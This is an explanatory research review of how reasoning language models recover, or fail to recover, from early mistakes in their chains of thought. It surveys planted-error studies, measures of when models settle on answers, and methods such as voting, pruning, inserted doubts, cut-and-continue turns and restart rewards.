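| Gemma 3 4B | 95 → 39 | 85 → 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 61 | 87 → 80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 → 73 | 97 → 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98 → 92 | 96 → 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 92 | 99 → 91 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99 → 96 | 100 → 93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 → 98 | 99 → 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 98 |

The prediction holds for the large models but not for the small ones. In one problem, a boy has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and then gives half away. The planted step gave 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, the planted step was 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and used 33.

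The other three faults reduced accuracy only slightly on average. It fell by 2.8 points when the text included a claim that the problem's author believed a false equation, by 2.2 points when steps were missing and by 0.4 points when there were irrelevant remarks. The last figure is consistent with Yang and colleagues' findings about irrelevant text, because the remarks were inside a correct solution that often included the answer, so the model never had to abandon a wrong line of reasoning. The results for changed units also need some caution, because a question such as "How long will it take?" doesn't always specify minutes or seconds.

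Small models can recover from a wrong step. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, correctly answered 94.2% of von Recum and colleagues' logic problems after a wrong step. Ministral 8B, a general-purpose model of similar size, correctly answered 69% of school math problems after a wrong calculation. Training to reason may explain part of the gap, but the problems differ, and von Recum and colleagues had removed every problem that any of their models failed.

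### Harder problems

Yang and colleagues' questions included competition math and graduate-level science, while every problem in von Recum and colleagues' set was easy enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* suggests that this matters a great deal. The study planted one faulty step in the written reasoning of three models and sorted the outcomes into three types. In a bypass, the model ignores the fault and gets the right answer. In a self-correction, it points out the fault and then gets the right answer. In a propagation, it ends with a wrong answer. The table shows how often the error propagated, with the model's accuracy on undisturbed questions in brackets:

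| Model | GSM8K (school math) | MMLU (broad knowledge) | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more often on tasks that were harder for the model. The experiment used only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so the pattern isn't simply due to questions it couldn't solve. Getting a hard question right seems to depend more on each written step, while the model can often answer an easy question without the step.

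The three tests used different kinds of errors, but Gemma's results allow a cleaner comparison. Changed numbers and operators led the model to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school math and 64.5% on harder arithmetic problems. Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

Some of the exact rates are uncertain. Two people checked a random sample of the BIG-Bench Hard results and found propagation in 24% of them, while the study's automatic labels gave 44%. The human figure was still higher than the figures for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%), so the order of difficulty holds. The split between bypass and self-correction is much less certain. Bypass made up from 4% to 89% of the recoveries, depending on the instructions given to the labeling model.

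The low rates for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are little evidence of recovery within the thinking phase, because the researchers edited the text that the model wrote after that phase. If the finished chain of thought was still in the model's context, the model could have copied the right answer from it.

Silver and colleagues' findings are hard to reconcile with the low rate for Gemma on school math. They found that the larger Gemma 2 27B answered correctly only 12.1% of the time after an error in its own work on the same GSM8K test. The difference may come from the kinds of errors used. Silver and colleagues had a large model choose each change, which could misstate the problem itself, for example by turning "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5". The other study changed a number or an operator by a fixed rule, often late in the solution, where the correct values were still nearby. So "one wrong step"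 can range from a slip that a model can overlook to a misreading that changes the whole answer.

### Planted mistakes and real ones

Models seem to handle planted errors better than their own. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong calculation at the start of the thinking phase and compared the conclusion of the thinking with the final answer. On GSM8K, three distilled R1 models reached a wrong conclusion but then gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They explicitly corrected the error within the thinking in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B did so more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500.

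A model can therefore recover without visibly correcting the error in its chain of thought. The R1 models usually recover if judged by their final answers, but almost never if judged by visible corrections. To check whether the models had memorized the answers, Phan and colleagues tested them on new problems, and the recoveries persisted. The researchers attribute these silent corrections to an internal process that detects errors.

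Rescues, in which a model answers correctly despite reaching a wrong conclusion in its thinking, almost disappeared when no error was planted. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did best on GSM8K. Its thinking reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of questions, and it still answered correctly on 1.9%, or about one in nine of those cases. For Qwen3-4B the figure was about one in 20. Difficulty must be part of the reason, since a planted error can land on an easy question. Results from planted errors therefore probably overstate how often a model rescues its own mistakes.

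Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, give another reason for caution. In decision-making tests, they compared editing a model's chain of thought by hand with having the model regenerate the passage many times and keeping a version with the property they wanted. The edits by hand had small and unstable effects by comparison. A reasoning model may ignore a sentence inserted from outside but follow a similar one it wrote itself. This concern applies most to the steps planted by von Recum and colleagues, most of which came from a different, general-purpose model or from no model at all.

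### Mostly open-weight models

Nearly all this evidence comes from models with downloadable weights, because the companies behind the leading closed models rarely let outsiders insert text into the models' hidden reasoning. This restriction limited Liao and colleagues' benchmark and kept Yang and colleagues from testing OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The closed models in *Fragile Thoughts* completed a solution that someone else had begun, so their hidden reasoning was not altered. They may have recovered so well because they solved the problem from scratch. OpenAI's o3 appears in the error-finding table because that test only requires the model to read a solution.

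A few closed models have accepted text at the start of their visible answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used this to place the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. He defined a blind spot that compares the share of right final answers in the two cases:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

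General-purpose models overcame fewer errors in their own answers than when the same errors were in a user's message. The relative drop averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models, and was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. If Sonnet 4 overcame 80% of the errors in a user's message, it would overcome about 47% of the same errors in its own answer.

These closed models therefore had the same weakness to a lesser degree, at least in their visible answers. Both are more than a year old, and none of these experiments planted errors in the thinking of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Most of the models whose reasoning researchers could edit are distilled models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. DeepSeek-R1, the largest in Silver and colleagues' test, recovered best, so the leading models probably fail less often than the small ones did.

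## Why does an early mistake often go uncorrected?

A model has more steps in which to correct an early mistake than a late one. If the early mistake still decides the answer, the chance of correcting it at each step must be small, or must shrink as the chain of thought grows. Researchers have proposed several explanations. They have tested some by changing what a model had written, but have only correlational evidence for others.

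### A two-state model

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance of recovery. Suppose that after each step a chain of thought is either on track or off track. An on-track chain goes wrong at the next step with probability $e$, and an off-track chain recovers with probability $r$. The chance of being on track then changes from step to step by

$$P(k+1)=(1-e)\,P(k)+r\,(1-P(k))$$

and after $k$ steps it is

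$$P(k)=\frac{r}{e+r}+\left(P(0)-\frac{r}{e+r}\right)(1-e-r)^k$$

The first term is the level that a long chain approaches. The second is the influence of the starting point, which shrinks by a factor of $1-e-r$ at every step. The table gives the chance of being on track when $e$ is 2%. The rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

| Recovery rate per step | Right start, 10 steps | Wrong start, 10 steps | Right start, 50 steps | Wrong start, 50 steps |
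|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| 1% | 82% | 9% | 48% | 26% |
| 10% | 88% | 60% | 83% | 83% |

With no recovery, the formula reduces to the compounding of small errors that explains much of the Tower of Hanoi collapse. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) also assumes no recovery and derives a chance of success that falls exponentially with length. With a 10% chance of recovery at each step, a wrong start lowers the chance of being correct by 28 percentage points after ten steps and by almost nothing after 50. In this calculation, an early mistake does lasting harm only if recovery is rare.

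Real chains break the assumptions in several ways, one of which is that errors cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Part of that gap may arise because errors also became more common later in the chain.

Some mistakes also end the run, as when an agent deletes a file it needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a third state for these failures. Each step spent off track then risks permanent failure, so survival over a long run depends mainly on how quickly the agent detects and repairs its errors.

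The calculation's most important omission is that $r$, the chance of correcting an error at each step, may fall as the chain goes on. If it drops from 10% to 1% after the tenth step, a chain that started right has a 49% chance of being on track at step 50, and one that started wrong has a 41% chance, instead of 83% for both. If the model settles on an answer after ten steps and makes no further errors or corrections, the 28-point gap between the two chains at that step becomes permanent.

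The evidence that recovery becomes rarer later in a chain is mixed. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) cut failed chains from two Qwen3 base models at 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% of their length and had the models continue. The later the cut, the fewer chains recovered, and almost none recovered after the 90% cut. But this method always produces some decline, so the result doesn't show that $r$ falls.

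Studies that plant errors avoid this problem, but their results conflict. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports that errors in mathematical symbols did more damage the later they came, and attributes this to the model focusing more narrowly on one line of reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, late errors carried through to the answer less often than early ones.

### Each later line builds on the mistake

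Suppose a question involves 3 crates of 24 bottles at $2 a bottle, and the model writes that 3 × 24 = 62. The next line, 62 × 2 = 124, is correct arithmetic, and so is a line that subtracts a $24 discount to reach $100. The model finds no error if it rechecks either line. It has to redo the first multiplication to find the mistake, and each new line adds more text consistent with 62.

Based on this idea, *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) predicts that a model should recover most often from a copying error, because the right number is still in the question. It should recover less often from a calculation error, and least often from a wrong value that already appears several times. The planted-error experiments loosely fit this prediction, since models recovered better when their own correct work came first.

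*FoE* (2026) traces the same process in mistakes that reasoning models made on their own. It links each error to the earlier one that led to it, forming a "forest of errors." Within a chain, later attempts at a solution had larger and faster-growing forests than the first attempt. Many apparent corrections changed the wording but kept the wrong value. The link between later attempts and larger forests is only a correlation, and models probably make more attempts at questions they find hard. Liao and colleagues' changed-number experiment is better evidence of a causal effect.

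### The first word can set how much a model checks

The opening of a chain can matter even when it contains no mistake. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) made three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 begin their thinking with a particular word, such as "Okay," "Alright," "Let" or "To." On four sets of math problems, the choice of word changed accuracy by up to 20% and chain length by up to 5.8 times. "Okay" and "Alright" led to longer chains with more checking and better scores.

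In one problem, R1-Distill-Llama-8B had to add 66 and 50 in base 7, where the correct answer is 146. When the model chose its own opening, it found the correct middle digit, 4, but didn't keep it and answered 116. When it had to start with "Okay," it added the numbers directly, converted them to base 10 as a check and answered 146.

Starting with "Okay" also led to a wrong answer on a simpler question. Asked for the capital of Greece, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered Athens when its thinking began with "The," but when it began with "Okay," the model wrote several paragraphs of doubt and settled on Thessaloniki.

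The model and the question stayed the same in these tests, so the opening word caused the difference. In the two-state model, the word probably changed the recovery rate, since it affected how often the language model went back over its work. Nguyen and colleagues trace this sensitivity to the training data, which mixes direct solutions with long, self-checking ones, with no indication of why a solution takes one form or the other. Superficial cues then determine which form the model's solution takes.

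A smaller experiment shows how such training can make a model confident in a blind choice. Each problem defined variables, such as $m = n + 12$, in two chains that branched from the same starting variable. Only one chain led to the variable in the question. Nguyen and colleagues trained very small models on correct solutions, which followed the right branch without explaining the choice. As training continued, the models became more confident in their choice of branch, whether it was right or wrong.

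Nguyen and colleagues found that when each training solution began with a short reason for its choice, repeated attempts at a problem nearly always included a correct answer. They were studying how much a model's attempts vary, so they did not measure whether a single chain could recover after taking a wrong branch.

### Measuring when a model settles

A model may settle on an answer well before it writes one. This is fine if the model has already worked out the right answer, but premature if it has not yet done the reasoning that could have changed its answer.

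One way to detect premature commitment is to read the model's chain of thought. *TopoBench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles, has a rubric for identifying cases where a model adopts a configuration early and keeps building on it even though it violates the puzzle's constraints. The chain can mislead, though, because a model may keep expressing doubt after its answer has stopped changing.

Researchers cut a model's chain of thought at successive points and force an answer at each one. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the chance that the answer would be right if the model stopped there from the chance that it will be right at the end. Stopping there helps only when the first chance is higher.

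Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made three open-weight reasoning models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning on math, logic and science questions. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b's chains, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came near the middle of the chain on average, but its position varied greatly by model. Gemma-4-26B often settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

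To test whether the text after the jump mattered, researchers altered 20% of the numbers either before or after it in gpt-oss-20b's AIME chains and forced a new answer. The model kept its original answer in 95% of runs when the changes came after the jump and in 61% when they came before it. The two conditions were not symmetrical, because the model could still read the correct earlier work when the later numbers were altered, but had only the altered opening in the "before" condition.

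Scalena and colleagues studied only chains in which reasoning greatly raised the model's confidence in the correct answer. In these chains, gpt-oss-20b was often highly confident in a different answer and later dropped it. Chains with such guesses were about 688 tokens long, compared with 306 for those without. A model can therefore revise a first guess, at least before it settles on an answer.

### Settled before the verdict

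For questions with two possible answers, the moment of settling has an exact definition. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to write a few lines and end with a verdict. After every token, they computed the probability that the model would continue with each verdict and took the difference of the logarithms:

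$$\delta=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no})$$

A $\delta$ of 2 means that "yes" has 88% of the combined probability of "yes" and "no," and −2 means that "no" has 88%. The commitment time is the first token at which $\delta$ favors the model's eventual answer by at least 2 and after which it keeps favoring that answer until the verdict appears.

The model settled on a verdict about 17 tokens before stating it at around token 43. When asked whether one sum exceeded another, it settled about 31 tokens before stating its verdict at around token 37, so it had usually chosen within the first handful of tokens, probably before writing either sum. It was right 84.4% of the time on this task, and in eight of the wrong cases it had settled on the wrong verdict about 19 tokens before stating it.

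These results are correlations. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the model's internal state to push $\delta$ toward the other verdict, $\delta$ moved slightly but the written answer rarely changed. The lead was also shorter with a stricter answer format. A general-purpose model that writes 40 tokens is also a poor proxy for a reasoning model that writes thousands.

### Steps that no longer change the answer

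Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for settled answers inside the network. They used the logit lens, which turns the internal state at one layer into probabilities for the next token. After each reasoning step, they measured the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as settled if that probability was above 0.3. They then checked whether the answer had already appeared in the text.

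Across nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks, the internal signal and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the signal had stopped changing but the model kept writing what looked like reasoning. Three language models given only the text misclassified most of these steps.

Two interventions suggest that this writing has little effect. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. Cutting a chain at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step.

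This is better evidence of wasted text than of uncorrected mistakes, because the signal tracks the correct answer and can't show when a model settles on a wrong one. Reasoning training didn't have a consistent effect. These steps made up 57.6% of mismatches for Qwen2.5-32B and 37.4% for its R1-distilled version, but at 7 billion parameters the share rose slightly with distillation, from 53.0% to 57.9%.

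### Wrong answers settled by the midpoint

The most direct measure of premature commitment to wrong answers comes from multiple-choice questions about images. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) took the questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered wrongly after reasoning. They scored every option when the model had been given none, a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of its reasoning chain. They counted an error as premature commitment if the wrong option took the lead by the midpoint and kept it at every later check. On average, 33.8% of errors met this definition.

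So about two-thirds of the errors were not settled by halfway, and the leads were small. Before any reasoning, the correct option led on average, 0.285 to 0.268. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option led, 0.285 to 0.266. Pan and colleagues report no matching figure for questions the model got right, so the 33.8% doesn't show that settling early makes an error more likely.

Their intervention gives more evidence about causes. They left the written reasoning unchanged and shifted some of the model's attention from the text supporting its final answer to the relevant parts of the image, only while it wrote that answer. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.6 points on average. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of the right ones wrong. In the corrected cases, the model still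 had the evidence it needed but was giving more weight to its own text.

### Models rarely notice the error as they write it

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tests whether four general-purpose models with about 7 to 15 billion parameters notice their mistakes while writing. After every step of a math solution, the model had to state its confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step. Theron used only problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so the problems were not simply beyond its ability.

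At the first wrong step, the four models' average stated confidence ranged from 95.3% to 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of these errors for Llama-3.1-8B and at no more than 1.6% for the other three. Comparing the stated confidence for a right and a wrong step from the same position in a solution identified the wrong one 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Theron then cut the solutions right after the first wrong step, overwrote both confidence figures and had the model continue. He did the same after correct steps. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer when the figures read 95% and when they read 10%:

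| Model | After a wrong step, 95% → 10% | After a correct step, 95% → 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 → 27.5 | 92.6 → 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 20.8 | 81.8 → 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 → 8.4 | 69.7 → 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 → 24.5 | 93.8 → 75.7 |

The text was otherwise identical, so the low figure caused the change. All four models corrected more mistakes when they read a doubt that they had not expressed themselves. They also abandoned more correct work. For Llama, the gain after a wrong step was 10.2 points and the loss after a correct one was 13.0, so a doubt helps on balance only if more than

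$$\frac{13.0}{10.2+13.0}=56\%$$

of the doubts land on real errors. Llama's own confidence figures come nowhere near that.

Theron concludes that the models' main weakness is noticing errors, since they can respond to a doubt. But they are also weak at repairing errors. When he added a sentence that named the wrong step, they reached the right answer only 13% to 43% of the time. In the planted-error experiments, too, recognizing a bad passage was not enough for them to recover.

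Checking an answer may require the same knowledge the model lacked when it made the mistake. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science problems, five models without a thinking phase reviewed their own answers, making 342 worse and 233 better.

Reasoning models express doubt far more often than general-purpose models. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to find reasoning chains that took a wrong path, corrected it and reached the right answer. These made up less than 1% of responses from general-purpose and base models, while four reasoning models each produced more than 600. Most corrections followed a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check, but 22% to 35% followed doubt with no visible error.

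This second kind of doubt matters because many wrong chains never contradict themselves. However, only about a quarter of such doubts came when the chain was wrong. In a test on failed chains from base models, inserting a bare doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" led to the right answer about 15% of the time. Some of those chains would have recovered if continued afresh without the doubt, but the advantage of inserting one grew the later the chain was cut.

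### The car-wash question

More thinking can't help if the model never examines the assumption that decides the question. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that someone wanted to wash their car and asked, "The car wash is 100 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The person has to drive, because the car must be there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had earlier recommended walking, and Jo wanted to know whether a smaller, open-weight model would too.

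Jo used five versions of the instructions that come before the question, each with thinking on and off, for 210 responses. In the first full run, he limited responses to 1,024 tokens. With thinking on, the model recommended walking in 45% to 95% of responses, depending on the instructions, which made thinking look helpful. But 35 of the thinking responses contained no recommendation. Jo read them and found that 31 had run out of tokens mid-thought. The score had counted them as not wrong.

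He reran the thinking responses with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and none were cut off. The model now recommended walking 85% to 100% of the time, the same range as with thinking off. The earlier cutoffs had made thinking look useful, the opposite of the tight limit's effect in *The Coupling Tax*.

Thinking did help in a few cases, as nine of the ten responses that recommended driving came with thinking on. The instructions made little difference, even when they stated that the car was parked in the driveway. In one response with thinking on, the model wrote that the car might already be near the car wash, then continued without determining where it was.

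Jo also looked for signs that the model had chosen before it answered. He used a second model, trained to answer questions about the first model's internal states. Just before the recommendation appeared, the second model's output was "walk" for 15 of 22 responses (68%), compared with 17% of probes on unrelated text. The output was "walk" even for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving, which suggests that walking was the default and that longer reasoning sometimes overrode it.

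The readings depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question to the second model. They are also correlations, because he did not change the internal states to see whether the answer changed. The behavioral result is more reliable, but it comes from one question and one model with 8 billion parameters.

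## What helps a model abandon a bad start?

A model can't delete what it has written, but the software around it can, and training can teach the model to signal for a restart. Either way, something has to identify the bad openings. Leaving aside length limits, continuing from the model's own openings leads to the right answer exactly as often, on average, as starting over from the question, because starting over just produces another such opening. Discarding openings at random therefore doesn't improve accuracy.

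The test that Kim and colleagues ran on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gives a sense of the stakes. A wrong opening cost the model 12 points of accuracy and a correct one added 20. Restarting wins back the 12 points or throws away the 20, so it pays only if more than

$$\frac{20}{12+20}=62.5\%$$

of the discarded openings are wrong.

### Continue or restart?

Restarting can work better than continuing because it removes the text that misleads the model. In their study of thinking traps, Chen and colleagues describe a geometry problem in which a model assumed early that certain points lay on one circle. The model then kept justifying this assumption instead of revising it. The researchers' method cut the chain before the assumption and told the model to derive the figure again. With the assumption gone from its context, the model found the correct irregular figure and the right answer.

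Which choice is better varies by model, even among recent ones. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) compares continuing a math solution with restarting it, one block of extra tokens at a time. The table shows the average number of solved trials lost by always making the same choice, so lower is better:

| Model | Always continue | Always restart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 |
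| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 |

Averaged over these four models at seven token budgets, always continuing lost 4.30 trials and always restarting lost 2.13. A rule that predicted the better choice each time lost 1.50, modestly better than the best fixed choice for each model, which lost 1.79.

Restarting does the most damage when the model abandons a solution that was already complete and correct. *ARBOR* (2026), a study that locates failures in long reasoning chains, found that abandoning an unfinished line of reasoning mostly wasted tokens, because the model usually still reached the answer. But between a sixth and a third of failing chains had contained a finished correct solution, and after the model moved on from it, most of these chains ended in a wrong answer or ran out of tokens.

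### Taking a vote

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is meant to outvote bad chains of reasoning without correcting them. The software sends the same question several times with random sampling and returns the most common final answer. The answers can be generated in parallel, so the wait grows little, but the token cost rises with every vote.

Voting works when a model's wrong answers vary. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. A vote over enough samples will nearly always pick the right answer. If one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time instead, a large vote will nearly always pick that one, and adding votes makes this more likely.

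In early tests, 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on the GSM8K school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The gains on newer models are smaller. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025), accuracy leveled off after a few samples and sometimes fell with many more, while cost kept rising in proportion to the number of samples.

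Reasoning itself may make it harder to correct a model's errors by voting among its answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. On questions with open-ended answers, reasoning cut the number of different answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. It also made the set of problems on which a vote could change the result 2.7 times smaller. Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

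Voting works badly on hard multiple-choice questions because the errors are spread over only a few wrong options. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that voting hurts small models on most hard science problems. Neither agreement among the first few samples nor the uncertainty of individual tokens predicted which problems voting would help. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a vote over three answers roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

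Voting still helps some weaker general-purpose models. *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) tested a small model on a mix of science, math and coding questions. Voting over six varied samples got 64.9% of the answers right, compared with 56.2% under greedy decoding. Asking the model to criticize and revise its own answer raised accuracy only from 47.2% to 50.6%.

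### Keeping only the best openings

Voting spends as much on a hopeless chain as on a promising one. Liao and colleagues tried to stop the hopeless ones early, using the link they had found between a chain's opening and its final answer:

1. The model writes 64 openings of 512 tokens each.
2. A process reward model, a second network that scores the steps of a solution, rates the last step of each opening.
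3. The software keeps the 16 openings with the highest scores and drops the other 48.
4. The model finishes the 16 chains, and a majority vote picks the answer.

The tests covered four reasoning models on three sets of competition math problems and on GPQA. Compared with a vote over 64 full answers, average accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +1.1 points, while the models used 28% to 29% of the tokens. On the 2024 AIME, for example, Qwen3-8B wrote about 12,000 tokens per full answer. Sixteen full answers took about 192,000 tokens and the 48 discarded openings took another 25,000, for a total of about 216,000, compared with 766,000 for 64 full answers.

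The method still costs 18 times as much as a single answer, so it saves money only compared with a large vote. Part of that saving probably comes from voting with fewer answers, since accuracy levels off as more answers are added. An ordinary vote over 16 answers would need 25% of the large vote's tokens.

Openings of 256 tokens were too short for the reward model to judge well. The choice of reward model mattered little, as one with 72 billion parameters did about as well as one with 7 billion. All of these reward models specialize in math. On GPQA, the pruned vote scored from 2.0 points below the full vote to 2.0 points above it, depending on the model.

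Signals from inside the reasoning model may be a better source of scores than a separate judge. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) compares four kinds of signal for pruning 64 chains after 2,048 tokens. Internal signals beat those from an external judge, and signals learned from training data beat those that weren't.

Pruning can also remove duplicate chains rather than mistaken ones. According to *DeepPrune* (2025), over 80% of the computation in parallel sampling goes to chains equivalent to one another. Its judge model predicts from the first few hundred tokens which chains will duplicate others, so the software can stop the extras. The predictions score 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

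### Adding "Wait"

The simplest intervention is to add "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop, in the hope that it will recheck its work and find the mistake. This needs only one chain and no judge. Ghosal and colleagues used the same method to lengthen thinking.

The gains are small where they exist. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025), researchers trained a special token to work better than "Wait". It raised accuracy by up to 4 points, but brought no significant improvement where "Wait" brought none.

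In several other tests, forced continuation either failed to improve accuracy or lowered it. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it left the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model about the same and could lower that of a 70-billion-parameter one. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forced continuation did worse than ordinary sampling in almost every case with models distilled from R1. These models already check their work, and the extra text often replaced useful partial results instead of building on them.

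Adding "Wait" can partly help a model that stops too soon. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested a model that training on repeated solutions had made fragile. Adding "Wait" removed 41% of the model's extra loss of accuracy after one kind of further training and 6.5% after another. On undamaged models, it lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points in most conditions and by 9.3 points in one.

Adding "Wait" to a faulty chain of reasoning leaves the whole chain in place, so the model continues from the same text that led to the error. Jeon and colleagues tried cutting failed chains at various points before adding "Wait," "Hmm," an instruction to try another way, or an irrelevant word such as "turtle." Success rates still stayed close to those from simply continuing from the cut.

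### Cutting the chain and inserting a new turn

The same instruction worked much better when it arrived as a new message from the user. Jeon and colleagues built a correction method, UPTURN, on this difference:

1. The model writes 16 answers.
2. A very small network, the gate, estimates whether each answer is right.
3. For each doubtful answer, a second small network picks a paragraph break at which to cut.
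4. The software keeps the text before the cut, closes the model's turn and inserts a user message that says "Resolve this concisely."
5. The model continues from there, and the new answer replaces the old one.

The two small networks have about 66,000 and 130,000 parameters and read the text through a frozen 0.6-billion-parameter model. The reasoning model itself needs no training. The gate learned from 2,874 answers labeled right or wrong, and replacing its predictions with the true labels improved accuracy by less than a percentage point.

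Across four reasoning models and six math tests, UPTURN raised the average accuracy of answers from 37.1%, the average for 32 ordinary answers, to 55.3%. The accuracy of the answer that the gate rates highest, which is more relevant to a user who needs one answer, rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. With UPTURN, Qwen3-4B also wrote 36% fewer tokens per question on the 2024 AIME and finished 15% sooner. UPTURN raised average accuracy on GPQA by 13 to 19 points without any retraining on science.

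Much of UPTURN's gain seems to come from making the model finish. Jeon and colleagues limited each answer to 8,192 tokens, which cut off many chains. Their DeepSeek model scored only 5.8% on the 2024 AIME under that limit, and even an empty user message raised accuracy. When they raised the limit to about 24,000 tokens, 32 ordinary answers matched or slightly beat UPTURN on both Qwen3 models, though the DeepSeek model kept a 7-point gain. UPTURN is therefore good at getting an answer from a chain that is repeating itself, but it is less clear how well it corrects a chain that has room to continue.

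Keeping the text before the cut still helped. Cutting at the learned position worked better than cutting at a random paragraph break or discarding the flagged answer and starting again from the question. Zhu and colleagues had similarly found that, in a fraction of failed chains, the model could still reach a right answer from the last valid step, so a full restart would have discarded good work.

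### Rewarding a model for giving up

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model only for right answers, so a model with a hopeless chain of reasoning loses nothing by guessing. *Re2* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also lets the model write "It's better to redo the question" and start again.

Wang and colleagues first looked at why long chains fail. When two models answered the same question 128 times, the longer answers were less often right. In most wrong answers, the chance of recovering had already dropped sharply a fifth of the way through. They blame early mistakes, but one of their examples is less clear. The task is to find when a line touches a circle. The short answer derives the line as −8x + 6y + 8k + 7 = 0 and solves the problem. The long answer derives the same line, but goes wrong when it abandons this good start, begins again from misread coordinates and replaces 8*k*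 with −6*k*.

The training procedure, Re², therefore has to reward a restart only when the current chain is worse than a new one. For each question, the model writes eight answers, and the software cuts each at a random point in its first 80%. The model then continues eight times from each cut. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A request to redo earns the estimated chance of solving the problem from a new start:

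$$r_{\text{redo}}=P(\text{right})\cdot\frac{1-P(\text{redo})^{R}}{1-P(\text{redo})}$$

The probabilities come from the continuations of the other seven openings. The fraction appears because a new attempt can end in another redo, up to a limit of $R=5$ rounds. If 40% of the other continuations are right, 30% are wrong and 30% ask to redo, the reward is

$$0.4\times\frac{1-0.3^5}{1-0.3}\approx 0.57$$

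A model does better by giving up when its current start has a 20% chance of leading to success, and by continuing when that chance is 80%.

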